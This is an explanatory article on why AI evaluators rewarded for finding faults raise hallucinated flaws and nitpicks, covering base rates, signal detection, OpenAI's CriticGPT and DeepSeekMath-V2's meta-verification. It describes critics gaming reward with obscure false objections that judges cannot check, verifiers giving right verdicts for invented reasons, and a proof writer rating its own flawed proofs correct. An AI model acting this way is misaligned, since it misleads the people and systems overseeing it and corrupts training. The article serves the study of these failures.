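# Spurious objections and nitpicking by AI evaluators rewarded for disagreement

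## What a spurious objection is and why rewarding disagreement produces it

A spurious objection is a complaint about a piece of work that is either false or too trivial to matter. AI systems now review much of what other AI systems write, and some of their objections are spurious. One short change to a Java program can illustrate both kinds.

*HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated code review at the software company Atlassian, includes a change in which a programmer replaces a call that fetches a user's record and waits for it with a call that runs in the background. An AI reviewer comments that the new code looks open to SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a program's input. The change contains no database query, so the comment is a hallucinated flaw, a claimed error that does not exist in the work under review. A nitpick about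 the same lines (an invented example) would be that the new variable, "f", should have a longer name, which is true but hardly worth the programmer's time.

As printed, the example also seems to contain a real mistake. The method is still declared to return a finished result, but the new code returns a pending one, which a Java compiler would reject. So a spurious objection isn't evidence that the work is sound, because the reviewer may have complained about the wrong thing.

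Researchers usually record nitpicks and invented flaws separately. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the paper on OpenAI's code critic CriticGPT, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors answer separate questions about nitpicks and "fake problems". In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) sorted models' reasons for rejecting correct programs, and kept invented requirements and imagined runtime errors apart from complaints about speed or style. The two faults sometimes overlap. CriticGPT once complained, correctly, that a function opened a file in read mode only, but added that this could create vulnerabilities, which was at best an exaggeration. A nitpick can also do as much damage as an invented flaw if it decides the verdict, and every case in Jin and Chen's nitpick categories is a correct program that a model rejected.

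### Why AI systems review each other

Human checking is slow. The contractors in the CriticGPT study, who reported a median of five years' Python experience, took around fifty minutes to write a critique of one fairly short answer. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe organisations that have to hand review to a second model because generative systems produce work much faster than people can check it. McAleese and colleagues also worry that as models improve, even experienced people lose the ability to judge their output reliably, though the models' training depends on such judgements.

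That training often takes the form of reinforcement learning. Each output the model produces receives a numerical score (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Where no program can compute the score, people rate a sample of outputs, and a reward model learns to predict their ratings and then supplies the score. CriticGPT was trained this way. It wrote several critiques of each answer, contractors rated them, a reward model learned to predict the ratings, and further training favoured critiques that the reward model scored highly. Because the procedure takes account of a critique's truth only through the ratings, a false critique that a rater likes is rewarded as much as a true one.

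A critic's verdict can also serve as the reward for another model, in which case its mistakes become part of that model's training.

### Four outcomes and the base rate

A critic either objects to a piece of work or accepts it, and the work either contains an error or does not.

| | The critic objects | The critic accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The work contains an error | valid objection | miss |
| The work is correct | false alarm | correct acceptance |

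Strictly speaking, an objection to flawed work is valid only if it names the actual error. Chen and colleagues checked this in their experiment and found that 98.1% of the rejections of flawed work cited the requirement that the work violated. Other experiments record only the verdict, so a critic can get credit for rejecting flawed work for the wrong reason.

Precision is the share of a critic's objections that are valid, and recall is the share of real errors that the critic catches. Precision depends heavily on how much of the work is wrong.

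Suppose a critic reviews 1,000 answers, of which 10% are wrong. It catches 80% of the wrong answers and faults 20% of the right ones, so it raises 80 valid objections and 180 false ones (20% of 900). Its precision is only about 31% (80/260), even though it gives the right verdict on 80% of the answers. A critic that never objected would be right on 90% of them while catching no errors, so accuracy alone can be a misleading measure.

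Now suppose the model that writes the answers improves until only 1% are wrong, while the critic stays the same. The critic now raises 8 valid objections and 198 false ones, so its precision falls to about 4%. If half the answers were wrong, its precision would be 80%. A test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers therefore overstates the precision of a critic that will later review mostly correct work.

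The base rate matters less when the verdicts serve as a training reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, shows that if a verifier's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right, the learning signal is multiplied by one minus the miss rate minus the false-alarm rate. For the critic above, this factor is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6, whatever the share of wrong answers. The condition is demanding, because a critic that faults long correct answers more often than short ones breaks it and would train the other model to be brief.

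Papers use "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite ways because they disagree about which result counts as "positive". Chen and colleagues count a rejection as positive, so they call the rejection of correct work a false positive. Jin and Chen count "correct" as positive, so they call the same mistake a false negative, as does *Checking the Checkers*. When Jin and Chen report a high false-negative rate, they mean that models often rejected correct code. Calling the rejection of correct work a "false alarm" and the acceptance of incorrect work a "miss" avoids the ambiguity.

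### When objecting pays

Suppose that a critic gains r when a judge (the person or model that gives the verdict) accepts its objection, loses c when the judge rejects it, and gets nothing for silence. Suppose also, for the moment, that the judge is always right. If the objection has probability p of being correct, raising it brings in on average

p·r − (1 − p)·c

and this is more than zero exactly when

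p > c/(r + c).

If the penalty for a rejected objection equals the gain from an accepted one, the critic should object whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If the penalty is nine times the gain, it should object only when it is at least 90% sure. If there is no penalty (c = 0), the threshold is zero and the critic should always object, since even a very doubtful complaint might be accepted and carries no penalty if rejected.

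*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes the same calculation for models that answer questions. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds t. Most of the popular benchmarks that the paper surveys have no such penalty, so a guess always scores at least as well as "I don't know". A critic's silence is similar to "I don't know", but the analogy is imperfect because many schemes score silence too. If a critic loses m for each miss and gains a for each correct acceptance, the threshold becomes (c + a)/(r + m + c + a). Penalizing misses lowers this threshold, while rewarding correct acceptance raises it and is therefore one way to discourage objections without penalizing them.

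These fractions matter even if a language model never calculates them, because the reward pushes its behaviour towards the point they mark. Training may stop well short of that point.

Judges, moreover, are not always right. McAleese and colleagues warn that contractors may struggle to check free-form critiques that make obscure claims. Let the judge recognise a false objection only with probability q and otherwise accept it, while accepting every true one. A false objection then costs the critic q·c − (1 − q)·r on average, in place of c, and the threshold falls to

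1 − r/(q(r + c)).

At equal stakes, a judge who recognises three in four false objections lowers the threshold for objecting from one half to one third. A judge who recognises only half of them lowers it to zero, so the critic always objects again, even though the rules still set a penalty as large as the gain. The penalty matters only to the extent that the judge can enforce it. Obscure complaints therefore have a higher expected reward than plain ones, because the judge is less likely to recognise the false ones (q is lower).

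A penalty for false claims barely affects nitpicks, because they are true. If anything, a harsh penalty makes them more attractive, because they are the safest objections a critic can raise. Only a reward that depends on how much an objection matters, or that falls with the time it takes to read, discourages them. The CriticGPT contractors had roughly similar instructions, to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise, and that avoided nitpicks.

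### Ability and threshold

A critic may raise false alarms because it cannot tell good work from bad, or because it objects on too little evidence. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, separates the two. It assumes that each piece of work presents the critic with some amount of evidence of error, more on average when the work is flawed, and that the critic objects when the amount passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average for flawed work and the average for correct work, in units of their spread. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. (Papers write it c, which has nothing to do with the penalty above.) Both follow from the share H of flawed work that the critic faults and the share F of correct work that it faults:

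d′ = z(H) − z(F), and criterion = −½(z(H) + z(F)),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A negative criterion means a critic quick to object.

The critic in the worked example has H = 0.8 and F = 0.2, so its d′ is 1.68 and its criterion is zero. The results below keep d′ fixed and change only the threshold, again for 1,000 answers of which 100 are wrong.

| Evidence required before objecting | Errors caught (of 100) | Correct answers faulted (of 900) | Precision |
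|---|---|---|---|
| More | 50 | 42 | 54% |
| As in the example | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Less | 95 | 436 | 18% |

A prompt that tells a critic to be strict can move it from the middle row of the table to the bottom row, where it catches 15 more errors but also faults 256 more correct answers. The critic is no better at telling errors from correct answers, though it would seem improved to someone who counted only the errors it caught.

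Real models differ in this way. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had three open-weight models check step-by-step solutions to math problems. Ministral-3-14B flagged 96.9% of the flawed solutions and 69.1% of the correct ones, while Qwen3.6-27B flagged 90.8% of the flawed solutions and 18.5% of the correct ones. With these rates, the formula gives a d′ of about 1.4 for Ministral and 2.2 for Qwen. Ministral caught the most errors of the three models but was the worst at distinguishing flawed solutions from correct ones.

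In a preliminary test, an instruction to be as strict as possible raised the false alarms of a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, by about 12 percentage points. The test did not measure whether the model also caught more errors. The main experiment measured both, but it made the models more lenient instead of stricter. Placing a finished example of checking and repair before the task raised the threshold for objecting in all 15 combinations of model and wording. This shift remained significant after statistical correction in 13 combinations, while the change in d′ was not significant in any. The test for d′ was only half as sensitive, so it could have missed a small gain. One of the researchers also read 50 of Ministral's original false alarms and judged 41 to be simply wrong, 8 to be defensible on a stricter reading of the task, and one to reflect a probable mistake in the answer key. Most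 of the objections that the higher threshold removed were therefore probably hallucinated.

Research on a related decision, whether a model should act at all, shows more clearly that the threshold can move alone. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found two models with almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64) on a test of when to use a software tool, although one rarely used it and the other used it most of the time. The researchers shifted the threshold, with no significant change in sensitivity, by altering models' internal activations and then training models to imitate their altered copies. Accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant to act and fell in those that had been too ready to act.

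Chen and colleagues observed the shift towards objection in AI reviewers. Five models checked a system's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, and the researchers varied how much detail the system gave about its own checking. When the review excerpts did not name the restaurant, the more detailed account raised false alarms from 39% to 60% and cut accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70, while sensitivity (d′) rose from 2.42 to 2.66. That small rise means little because it rests on very few misses. The models caught nearly every planted error throughout, so greater suspicion could uncover almost no more. Most of the effect came from three models, while the other two, both from Anthropic, barely changed. Naming the restaurants reduced false alarms considerably, but in those three models they still rose when the account was more detailed.

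Whether a lower threshold is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of good and bad recommendations, the change they measured does more good than harm only if a miss is more than about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. If one recommendation in ten were bad, a miss would have to be more than about 135 times as harmful, at the same error rates.

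## OpenAI's CriticGPT: catching more bugs at the price of more false ones

In June 2024, McAleese and colleagues published the first close measurement, on data from a working assistant, of how many more spurious objections a critic raises as it catches more errors. Their critic, CriticGPT, is a version of GPT-4 and is now too old for its error rates to be a guide to those of current critics. The study matters for its method. OpenAI built an adjustable setting to trade false alarms against misses and measured its effects, but did not know which value to choose.

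### Critiques of summaries in 2022

The idea came from an earlier OpenAI paper, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). They trained language models to criticise short summaries, each covering one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. The models learned by imitating critiques written by hired labellers and were not rewarded for finding flaws.

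When asked for a critique, the model had to give one, even if the summary was perfect. Every critique in the training data followed a "yes" to the question of whether the summary had a flaw, and the researchers supplied the "yes" themselves when they wanted a new critique. In one published sample, the question asked for three approaches to instrumental accompaniment in Bach's motets, and the answer listed three in one sentence. The model estimated the chance of a flaw at about 18% but still produced three objections: that the answer should explain "a cappella", that it could be a complete sentence, and that its pronouns could be clearer. The answer was already a complete sentence and had no pronouns. A labeller marked all three objections unhelpful.

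In the main experiment, labellers listed as many flaws in a summary as they could find, and some of them also saw eight model-written critiques of it. Unassisted labellers criticised 54% of model-written summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while assisted labellers criticised 78% and gave an average of 4.9. OpenAI's announcement, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), described the result as finding 50% more flaws, though strictly the labellers had written more critiques. As Saunders and colleagues pointed out, people who see many critiques may sometimes accept bad ones, and the same figures would then reflect labellers marking down good work.

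The researchers tested this on summaries in which a labeller had deliberately hidden a flaw. That labeller described the flaw and later judged the critiques that others wrote. With assistance, labellers found the hidden flaw in 45% of cases, up from 27% without it. The share of their critiques that were valid was nearly the same (73% without help, 71% with it), but the number of valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. The number of invalid critiques must therefore also have risen, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

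Labellers with help were therefore about as precise as those without it, at least on this material. But every summary in the test had a planted flaw, so the result doesn't measure how often assistance leads people to fault a good one. Saunders and colleagues list this as a limitation, noting that a misleading critique of good work may look just like a sound critique of poor work. They also found some assisted critiques nit-picky, and minor complaints increased the most.

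### Tampering

For CriticGPT, OpenAI kept the idea of a planted flaw but changed most of the rest of the method. The questions and answers came from ChatGPT's training data, filtered to answers that were at least half Python. OpenAI trained the critic with reinforcement learning instead of imitation alone. Each critique quoted passages from the answer and commented on each one. In the file-opening example described earlier, where CriticGPT exaggerated the danger of read mode, it also quoted a line that checked whether a file's path began with "/safedir" and correctly objected that a directory with a similar name would pass.

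For most of the training answers, a contractor inserted a subtle bug into ChatGPT's code, then described it as if they had caught it in a review. McAleese and colleagues call this step tampering. One illustration is a Python function that should return a list of n separate empty lists. The tampered version repeats a single empty list n times. The two results look identical when printed, but changing any inner list in the tampered result changes all of them.

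Contractors also ran a critic on the tampered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This check made the bugs noticeably subtler, even though OpenAI did not enforce it strictly. Small classifiers trained to tell tampered code from untouched code did poorly, which suggests the editing left no obvious traces.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the tampered code, three from models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. For each critique they answered several questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

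- Did it catch the inserted bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problem? (The study calls a critique that misses none "comprehensive".)
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
- Did it contain at least one fake problem?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, compared with the others?

The separate questions are needed because a critique can be right about one thing and wrong about another. McAleese and colleagues give the example of two critiques, one that correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim, and one that raises two minor quibbles and makes no mistakes. The first is arguably more useful despite its false claim.

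However, the reward model learned to predict only the overall ranking, so a false claim carried no fixed penalty. The penalty depended on how much contractors lowered the overall rating when they noticed the claim.

### What a known bug does for the ratings

Without a planted bug, a contractor has to work out what is wrong with the code and whether each critique is right about it. On real ChatGPT answers with low ratings, contractors showed little agreement about which of two critiques was better. They agreed considerably more on code with a planted bug, where they had a description of the bug, and they agreed most on whether a critique had caught it. To judge that, a contractor only has to compare the critique with the description, so sounding expert doesn't help a critique that misses the bug.

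Better agreement should produce a better reward model. Critics that OpenAI trained without the tampered code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, although GPT-4 rather than contractors graded this comparison. McAleese and colleagues suspect that noisier ratings made the reward model worse.

Planting a bug tells the contractor about only one error in advance, though. If the critique names another, the contractor must still investigate whether it exists, and contractors agreed less about nitpicks and hallucinated problems than about the planted bug. Tampering thus improves the reward for catching errors more than the penalty for inventing them. (Some later critics add meta-verification, a check on whether the flaws that a critique names are real.) Tampering also means that the critic trained mostly on code that contained a bug.

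One published critique illustrates the difficulty. The code under review encrypts and decrypts a message. CriticGPT objected that the code discarded the authentication tag, a short value that lets the recipient detect changes to the message, and that it imported its encryption library under a name that could clash with an older, insecure library. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is hallucinated, but they don't identify it. The complaint about the tag is sound, because the decrypting function never checks one. The complaint about the library's name is therefore more likely to be hallucinated, but a contractor would need to know how Python's encryption packages are named to be sure.

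### A dial for the number of objections

The critic trained with reinforcement learning was rather cautious, so OpenAI used a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search to get longer critiques from it without retraining.

1. A program adds the marker that opens a quotation, so that the critic has to pick out some part of the answer and comment on it. The critic writes four versions.
2. The reward model scores the four, and the program keeps the best two.
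3. The program opens another quotation at the end of each of these, and the critic continues each in four ways, which gives eight longer critiques. The program again keeps the best two.
4. After four rounds there are 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques of various lengths. From all 28, the program returns the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + modifier × number of highlighted problems.

The modifier is a bonus for each additional objection. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the search has produced three critiques worth considering.

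| Critique | Reward-model score | Highlighted problems | Total at modifier 0.1 | Total at 0.25 | Total at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1 | 2.10 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| B | 1.6 | 3 | 1.90 | 2.35 | 3.10 |
| C | 0.7 | 6 | 1.30 | 2.20 | 3.70 |

The search returns A when each objection is worth 0.1 points, B at 0.25, and C at 0.5. B has two more objections than A but scores 0.4 points lower, so it ranks above A only when an objection is worth more than 0.2 points. C has three more objections than B but scores 0.9 points lower, so it ranks above B only when an objection is worth more than 0.3.

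The bonus is the same for a true objection and a false one. Only the reward model's score discourages false objections, and a larger modifier gives that score less weight, so raising the modifier has much the same effect as lowering the threshold for objecting. OpenAI tried four settings, at which CriticGPT highlighted an average of two, three, four and five problems, and used the setting that averaged four for most of its results.

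Every round starts with a forced quotation, so each of the 28 candidates contains at least one highlighted passage. Like the 2022 critic, the search has no obvious way to indicate that an answer is fine. This hardly matters when the code is known to contain a bug, as it was in the main tests.

### Who preferred what

OpenAI tested CriticGPT on code with two kinds of bugs. Inserted bugs were added to the code deliberately. Natural bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, taken from answers that a contractor had given a low score with a clear explanation of the problem. The natural bugs are more realistic but easier to find, since a person had already caught every one.

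CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone. Contractors, who didn't know who wrote each critique, preferred the model-written ones to human ones more than 80% of the time. After reading the human critiques, McAleese and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to shorter reviews, and then to unfamiliar libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

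The best-known figure from the study is a 63% preference rate on natural bugs. In the abstract, McAleese and colleagues report that contractors preferred model critiques to human ones 63% of the time. In the accompanying post, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI reports the same rate for CriticGPT over ChatGPT. The detailed results support both descriptions, with CriticGPT preferred 62.8% of the time over people and 62.7% over ChatGPT, counting a tie as half a win.

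Neither figure measures accuracy. Human critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and hallucinated problems than either model's, yet contractors still preferred CriticGPT's. They may have valued the extra bugs CriticGPT caught more than they minded the false claims, liked the style, or failed to notice some of the false claims. The reward model learned to predict the same kind of overall rating that favoured these critiques.

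CriticGPT did make fewer spurious claims than ChatGPT, which OpenAI gives as part of the reason that contractors preferred it.

### The measured trade-off

McAleese and colleagues plotted the trade-off between how comprehensive each critic was on natural bugs and how well it avoided nitpicks and hallucinated problems. Both scales use Elo ratings, as in chess, but calculate them from comparisons between two critiques. A critic with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their comparisons.

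The four settings of the dial trace out a curve along which critiques highlight more problems, become more comprehensive, and contain more spurious claims. This is called a Pareto curve if no available setting improves one quantity without worsening the other. Similarly, models that hallucinated more bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

CriticGPT without the search was much more precise than ChatGPT but could be less comprehensive. Reinforcement learning had made the critic more conservative, even though its task was to find fault. Contractors' deductions for false claims and nitpicks seem to have had some effect. McAleese and colleagues add that CriticGPT was trained with less compute than the ChatGPT it was compared with. They also found that it had learned to ignore many kinds of error that contractors rarely inserted, so part of its apparent caution was a failure to catch those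 errors.

A higher threshold for reporting problems could explain a gain in precision that comes with a loss of recall. For a fairer comparison, OpenAI trained another version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of compute to CriticGPT's. Compared with this version, CriticGPT without the search had both higher precision and higher recall on natural bugs. A change of threshold alone cannot produce both gains, so the training had improved CriticGPT's ability to tell real problems from imagined ones.

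The search did less without CriticGPT's training. When OpenAI ran it on ordinary ChatGPT with the reward model trained on critiques, ChatGPT's critiques became more comprehensive but never reached the precision of CriticGPT's. Users can adjust the search to choose a balance between comprehensiveness and precision, but a better tradeoff has to come mostly from better training.

### Adding a person

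Contractors also worked with CriticGPT as a team. They started with CriticGPT's critique already filled in and could keep, edit or delete its comments, or add new ones. They often kept or deleted comments but rarely added any.

Deletion helped the teams produce critiques that were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's but contained fewer spurious claims, a better tradeoff than the models could reach alone. The teams' critiques were also much more comprehensive than those of unassisted people, but they contained more spurious claims, so contractors let through false objections that they would not have thought of themselves.

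Other contractors preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted people in 60.4% of comparisons. The figure for CriticGPT alone was 62.8%. The difference is within the margin of error, but it is no evidence that raters noticed or valued the teams' greater precision.

OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a similar problem in fact-checking. Raters who saw an AI assistant's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unassisted raters on items the assistant got wrong, and they did not always follow the assistant when it was right. People can filter out a critic's false objections, but not reliably, and a well-argued false objection may be harder to dismiss than one given without an argument.

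A less publicised experiment tested more directly whether critiques improve people's verdicts. OpenAI took difficult programming-contest problems and paired a solution that passed the official tests with one that failed. Contractors had twenty minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Critiques of both solutions gave them no significant help. The critic was an early version without the search, and McAleese and colleagues think it was at a disadvantage because they had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but only one critique of each. Even so, the benefit seen on buggy code did not appear in this test, the one that set correct code beside incorrect code and had a known right answer.

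### Answers rated "flawless"

OpenAI also tested CriticGPT (without the search) on a large number of ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of them not about code. Whenever CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

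The two percentages have different denominators, so they don't show that CriticGPT quadrupled the number of errors found. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT claimed a problem. If it had claimed one in a quarter of all the answers, it would have found errors in 6% of them (0.25 × 24%), the same share as a second person found without help. If it had claimed one in every answer, the share would have been 24%. The contractors in the first group had also just read an argument that the answer was flawed, which may have swayed some of them.

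The 24% is more informative as a rough estimate of precision. On answers that a person had already approved, about one in four of CriticGPT's objections led to a substantially lower rating. Some of the others may have identified real but smaller problems. Still, these conditions are much closer than the tests on buggy code to those of a critic that reviews mostly good work.

McAleese and colleagues found that looking first at the answers whose critiques had the highest reward-model scores raised the chance of finding a real problem and lowered the rate of hallucinated ones. This amounts to setting a higher threshold, which leaves some answers unchecked.

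### Where to set the dial

OpenAI wanted to use critiques to improve ChatGPT's training data, but the best balance between missed bugs and false ones for that purpose is unknown. To find it, McAleese and colleagues would have had to collect a separate set of ratings at each balance, train a model on each set and compare the results, which they considered too expensive. They assumed instead that if contractors catch more bugs, the resulting model will be better. They acknowledge that this assumption could be wrong, because a critic may remove some human biases and introduce new ones. If it pushes every contractor towards the same mistake, the mistake will not average out across the data.

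The code in the study was also short, with no multi-file projects, and a comment on one passage could explain each bug. McAleese and colleagues describe the absolute rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs as still "quite high", despite the improvement over ChatGPT. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) credit CriticGPT with shaping the methods behind OpenAI's later code reviewer but judge CriticGPT unsuitable for deployment. For the later reviewer, they gave up some recall for precision.

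## DeepSeekMath-V2 and other critics trained by reinforcement learning

CriticGPT's reward came from contractors' ratings, and contractors sometimes overlooked false claims. In mathematics, experts can grade a set of proofs in advance, and a program can then reward a critic for giving the same grades. Persuasive writing does not increase this reward. But the reward depends only on the grade, so a critic that gives the right grade is rewarded even if it invents its reasons.

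*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., November 2025) describes this problem, which arose when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was training a verifier for mathematical proofs. To address it, the researchers rewarded the verifier for its reasons as well as its verdict.

### A reward for the right score

DeepSeek wanted to train a model to write proofs, using a verifier's scores as the reward. Earlier training had rewarded models for correct final answers, which doesn't help when the task is to prove a statement. Models trained that way also tended to accept proofs with obvious errors, so the original problem was missed errors rather than false objections.

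The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write and repeatedly refine proofs. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, summarises any flaws it finds and gives a score. It gets no reward unless its response has the required format. If it does, the reward is

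1 − |s′ − s|,

where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the expert's.

This reward penalizes false alarms on a correct proof. A verifier that claims a minor flaw receives 0.5 instead of 1, and one that claims a fatal flaw receives 0. If p is the verifier's probability that the proof deserves less than full marks, the expected reward for a score of 1 is ½ − p higher than for a score of 0.5. Marking the proof down therefore raises the expected reward only when p is above one half, the same threshold as for a critic whose penalty equals its gain.

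The middle score leaves some room for nitpicks because it covers omitted details. Whether an omission loses half a mark depends on how strict the experts were, and the verifier learns to match their strictness.

### Full reward for an invented flaw

In an invented example, a student must prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. The student rewrites the expression as (n − 1)n(n + 1), notes that one of any two consecutive numbers is even, and concludes that the product is divisible by 6. The proof never shows that the product is divisible by 3, so the expert gives it 0.

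One verifier falsely claims that the factorisation is wrong and gives the proof 0, so its reward is 1 − |0 − 0| = 1. Another finds the missing step but considers it minor and gives the proof 0.5, so its reward is 0.5, half that of the verifier that invented an error.

This can happen only on flawed proofs, where the verdict does not reveal the false objection. It still does harm because DeepSeek's system also uses the verifier's objections to revise proofs. A model that received the first objection would rework a correct factorisation and might leave the gap unfixed. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which covers verifiers that check whether an image matches a prompt, similarly criticises rewarding verdicts alone, because a model can earn that reward by guessing.

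AI critics often reach the right verdict for poor reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had experts analyse 888 model-written proofs of university-level statements, then tested how well other models judged them. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs. The figure fell to 55.1% when counting only rejections whose explanations agreed with the experts' analysis, as judged by a grading model, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons.

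Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Critique to Verify*. They had a small model write critiques and kept only those with correct verdicts. People who read small samples of these critiques judged the content of only 77% to 80% to be accurate.

### Meta-verification

DeepSeek's remedy was to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to review the verifier's objections. Mathematicians first rated a set of the verifier's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those ratings. Its instructions set these rules:

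- If every flaw in the analysis is invalid, the rating is 0.
- If some are valid and some are not, the rating is 0.5.
- If all are valid, the rating is 1, unless the wording is inaccurate or the score doesn't follow from the flaws, in which case it is 0.5.
- An analysis that names no flaws counts as reasonable, even if the proof has an obvious error.

The verifier then continued its training with a new reward, the product of three parts:

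format × score × meta-verification rating.

The table shows the old and new rewards for several possible analyses, assuming the format is right and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Expert's score | Verifier's analysis | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Names the real flaw, scores 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Invents a flaw, scores 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | Names the real flaw and invents another, scores 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
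| 0 | Names no flaw, scores 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Names no flaw, scores 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Invents a minor flaw, scores 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The verifier's reward multiplies the score, which penalizes missed flaws, by the meta-verifier's rating, which penalizes invented ones. If the rating were the only reward, the verifier would do best to raise no objections, because the meta-verifier gives a good rating to any analysis without them.

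The new reward also changes when an objection is worthwhile. Suppose a proof is either correct or fatally flawed, the verifier believes with probability p that it is flawed, and if it is, the verifier can name the actual flaw with probability g. Objecting now earns p·g on average and accepting earns 1 − p, so objecting pays when

p > 1/(1 + g).

A verifier that is sure to find any flaw should still object when the probability of a flaw is above one half. If it has only an even chance of finding the flaw, the threshold rises to two thirds. Under the old reward, the threshold was the same in both cases, so a vague suspicion justified an objection as much as a specific one did. The change should reduce false alarms but cause the verifier to miss some flaws.

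The penalties have gaps, though. Adding one invented flaw to a real one halves the reward, but adding more does not reduce it further. A nitpick also passes the meta-verifier's test if it is true and does not distort the score.

On proofs held out from training, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs remained as accurate as before. However, these ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to earn high ratings from it. Some of the gain may therefore come from analyses with flaws that the meta-verifier misses. Measuring how much would require new ratings by mathematicians.

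The meta-verifier also has the weakness it was built to fix. It explains what is wrong with an analysis before rating it, but its training rewarded only the format and the rating. It could therefore dismiss an objection for an invented reason and still earn full reward if the mathematicians had also rejected the objection.

### Labels without mathematicians

As the proof-writing model improved, its errors became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues noticed that when mathematicians graded proofs with the verifier's objections in front of them, the work consisted largely of checking those objections, which a meta-verifier could do. They replaced the mathematicians with this procedure:

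1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a flaw m times. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. The program takes the analyses with the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed flaw, the proof gets 1. Proofs that fit neither rule are discarded or sent to an expert.

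A example with hypothetical error rates shows why the checks are needed. Each proof gets 16 analyses (n), each objection gets 5 checks (m), and a proof is labelled flawed if majority votes confirm at least 2 objections (k). Each analysis of a correct proof has a 10% chance of inventing a flaw, and each check has a 20% chance of wrongly confirming it. Without checks, 81% of correct proofs would receive at least one objection. With them, the vote confirms an invented flaw only about 6% of the time. If all the errors are independent and the invented flaws are equally severe, 0.4% of correct proofs are labelled flawed, 8.5% are set aside and the rest are labelled correct.

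The procedure can also work when the verifier usually misses the error. If each analysis has a 30% chance of finding a proof's flaw, and each check has an 80% chance of confirming it, the program labels about 96% of flawed proofs as flawed and 0.5% as correct.

This approach depends on checking a flaw being easier than finding one. A verifier may have to examine every step and notice something missing, while the meta-verifier can go straight to the step in question. It can settle an objection such as "the factorisation is wrong" by multiplying out three brackets. Shao and colleagues add that models learn meta-verification from fewer examples than verification. The advantage is smaller when an objection is vague or depends on specialist knowledge, as CriticGPT's complaint about the name of an encryption library did.

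In the last two rounds of training, the automatic procedure replaced human graders entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but do not give a rate of agreement. Expert assessment of the final proofs is stronger evidence that the verifier was useful. The finished system, which searched at length and checked its own proofs, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

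Majority voting is a simpler way to remove occasional false objections. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) had a model check each step of a solution 16 times and took the majority verdict. On 788 steps that the researchers had labelled themselves, the majority verdict matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check. Verifiers trained on these majority verdicts did better than those trained on single checks that a model had criticised and revised. They also did better than verifiers trained on checks by a model that had been shown the correct final answer. A checker that knew the solution's answer was wrong tended to fault sound steps as well.

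### A writer too easy on itself

Unlike an over-eager critic, the proof-writing model was too lenient. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim the proof was correct even when the separate verifier easily found errors.

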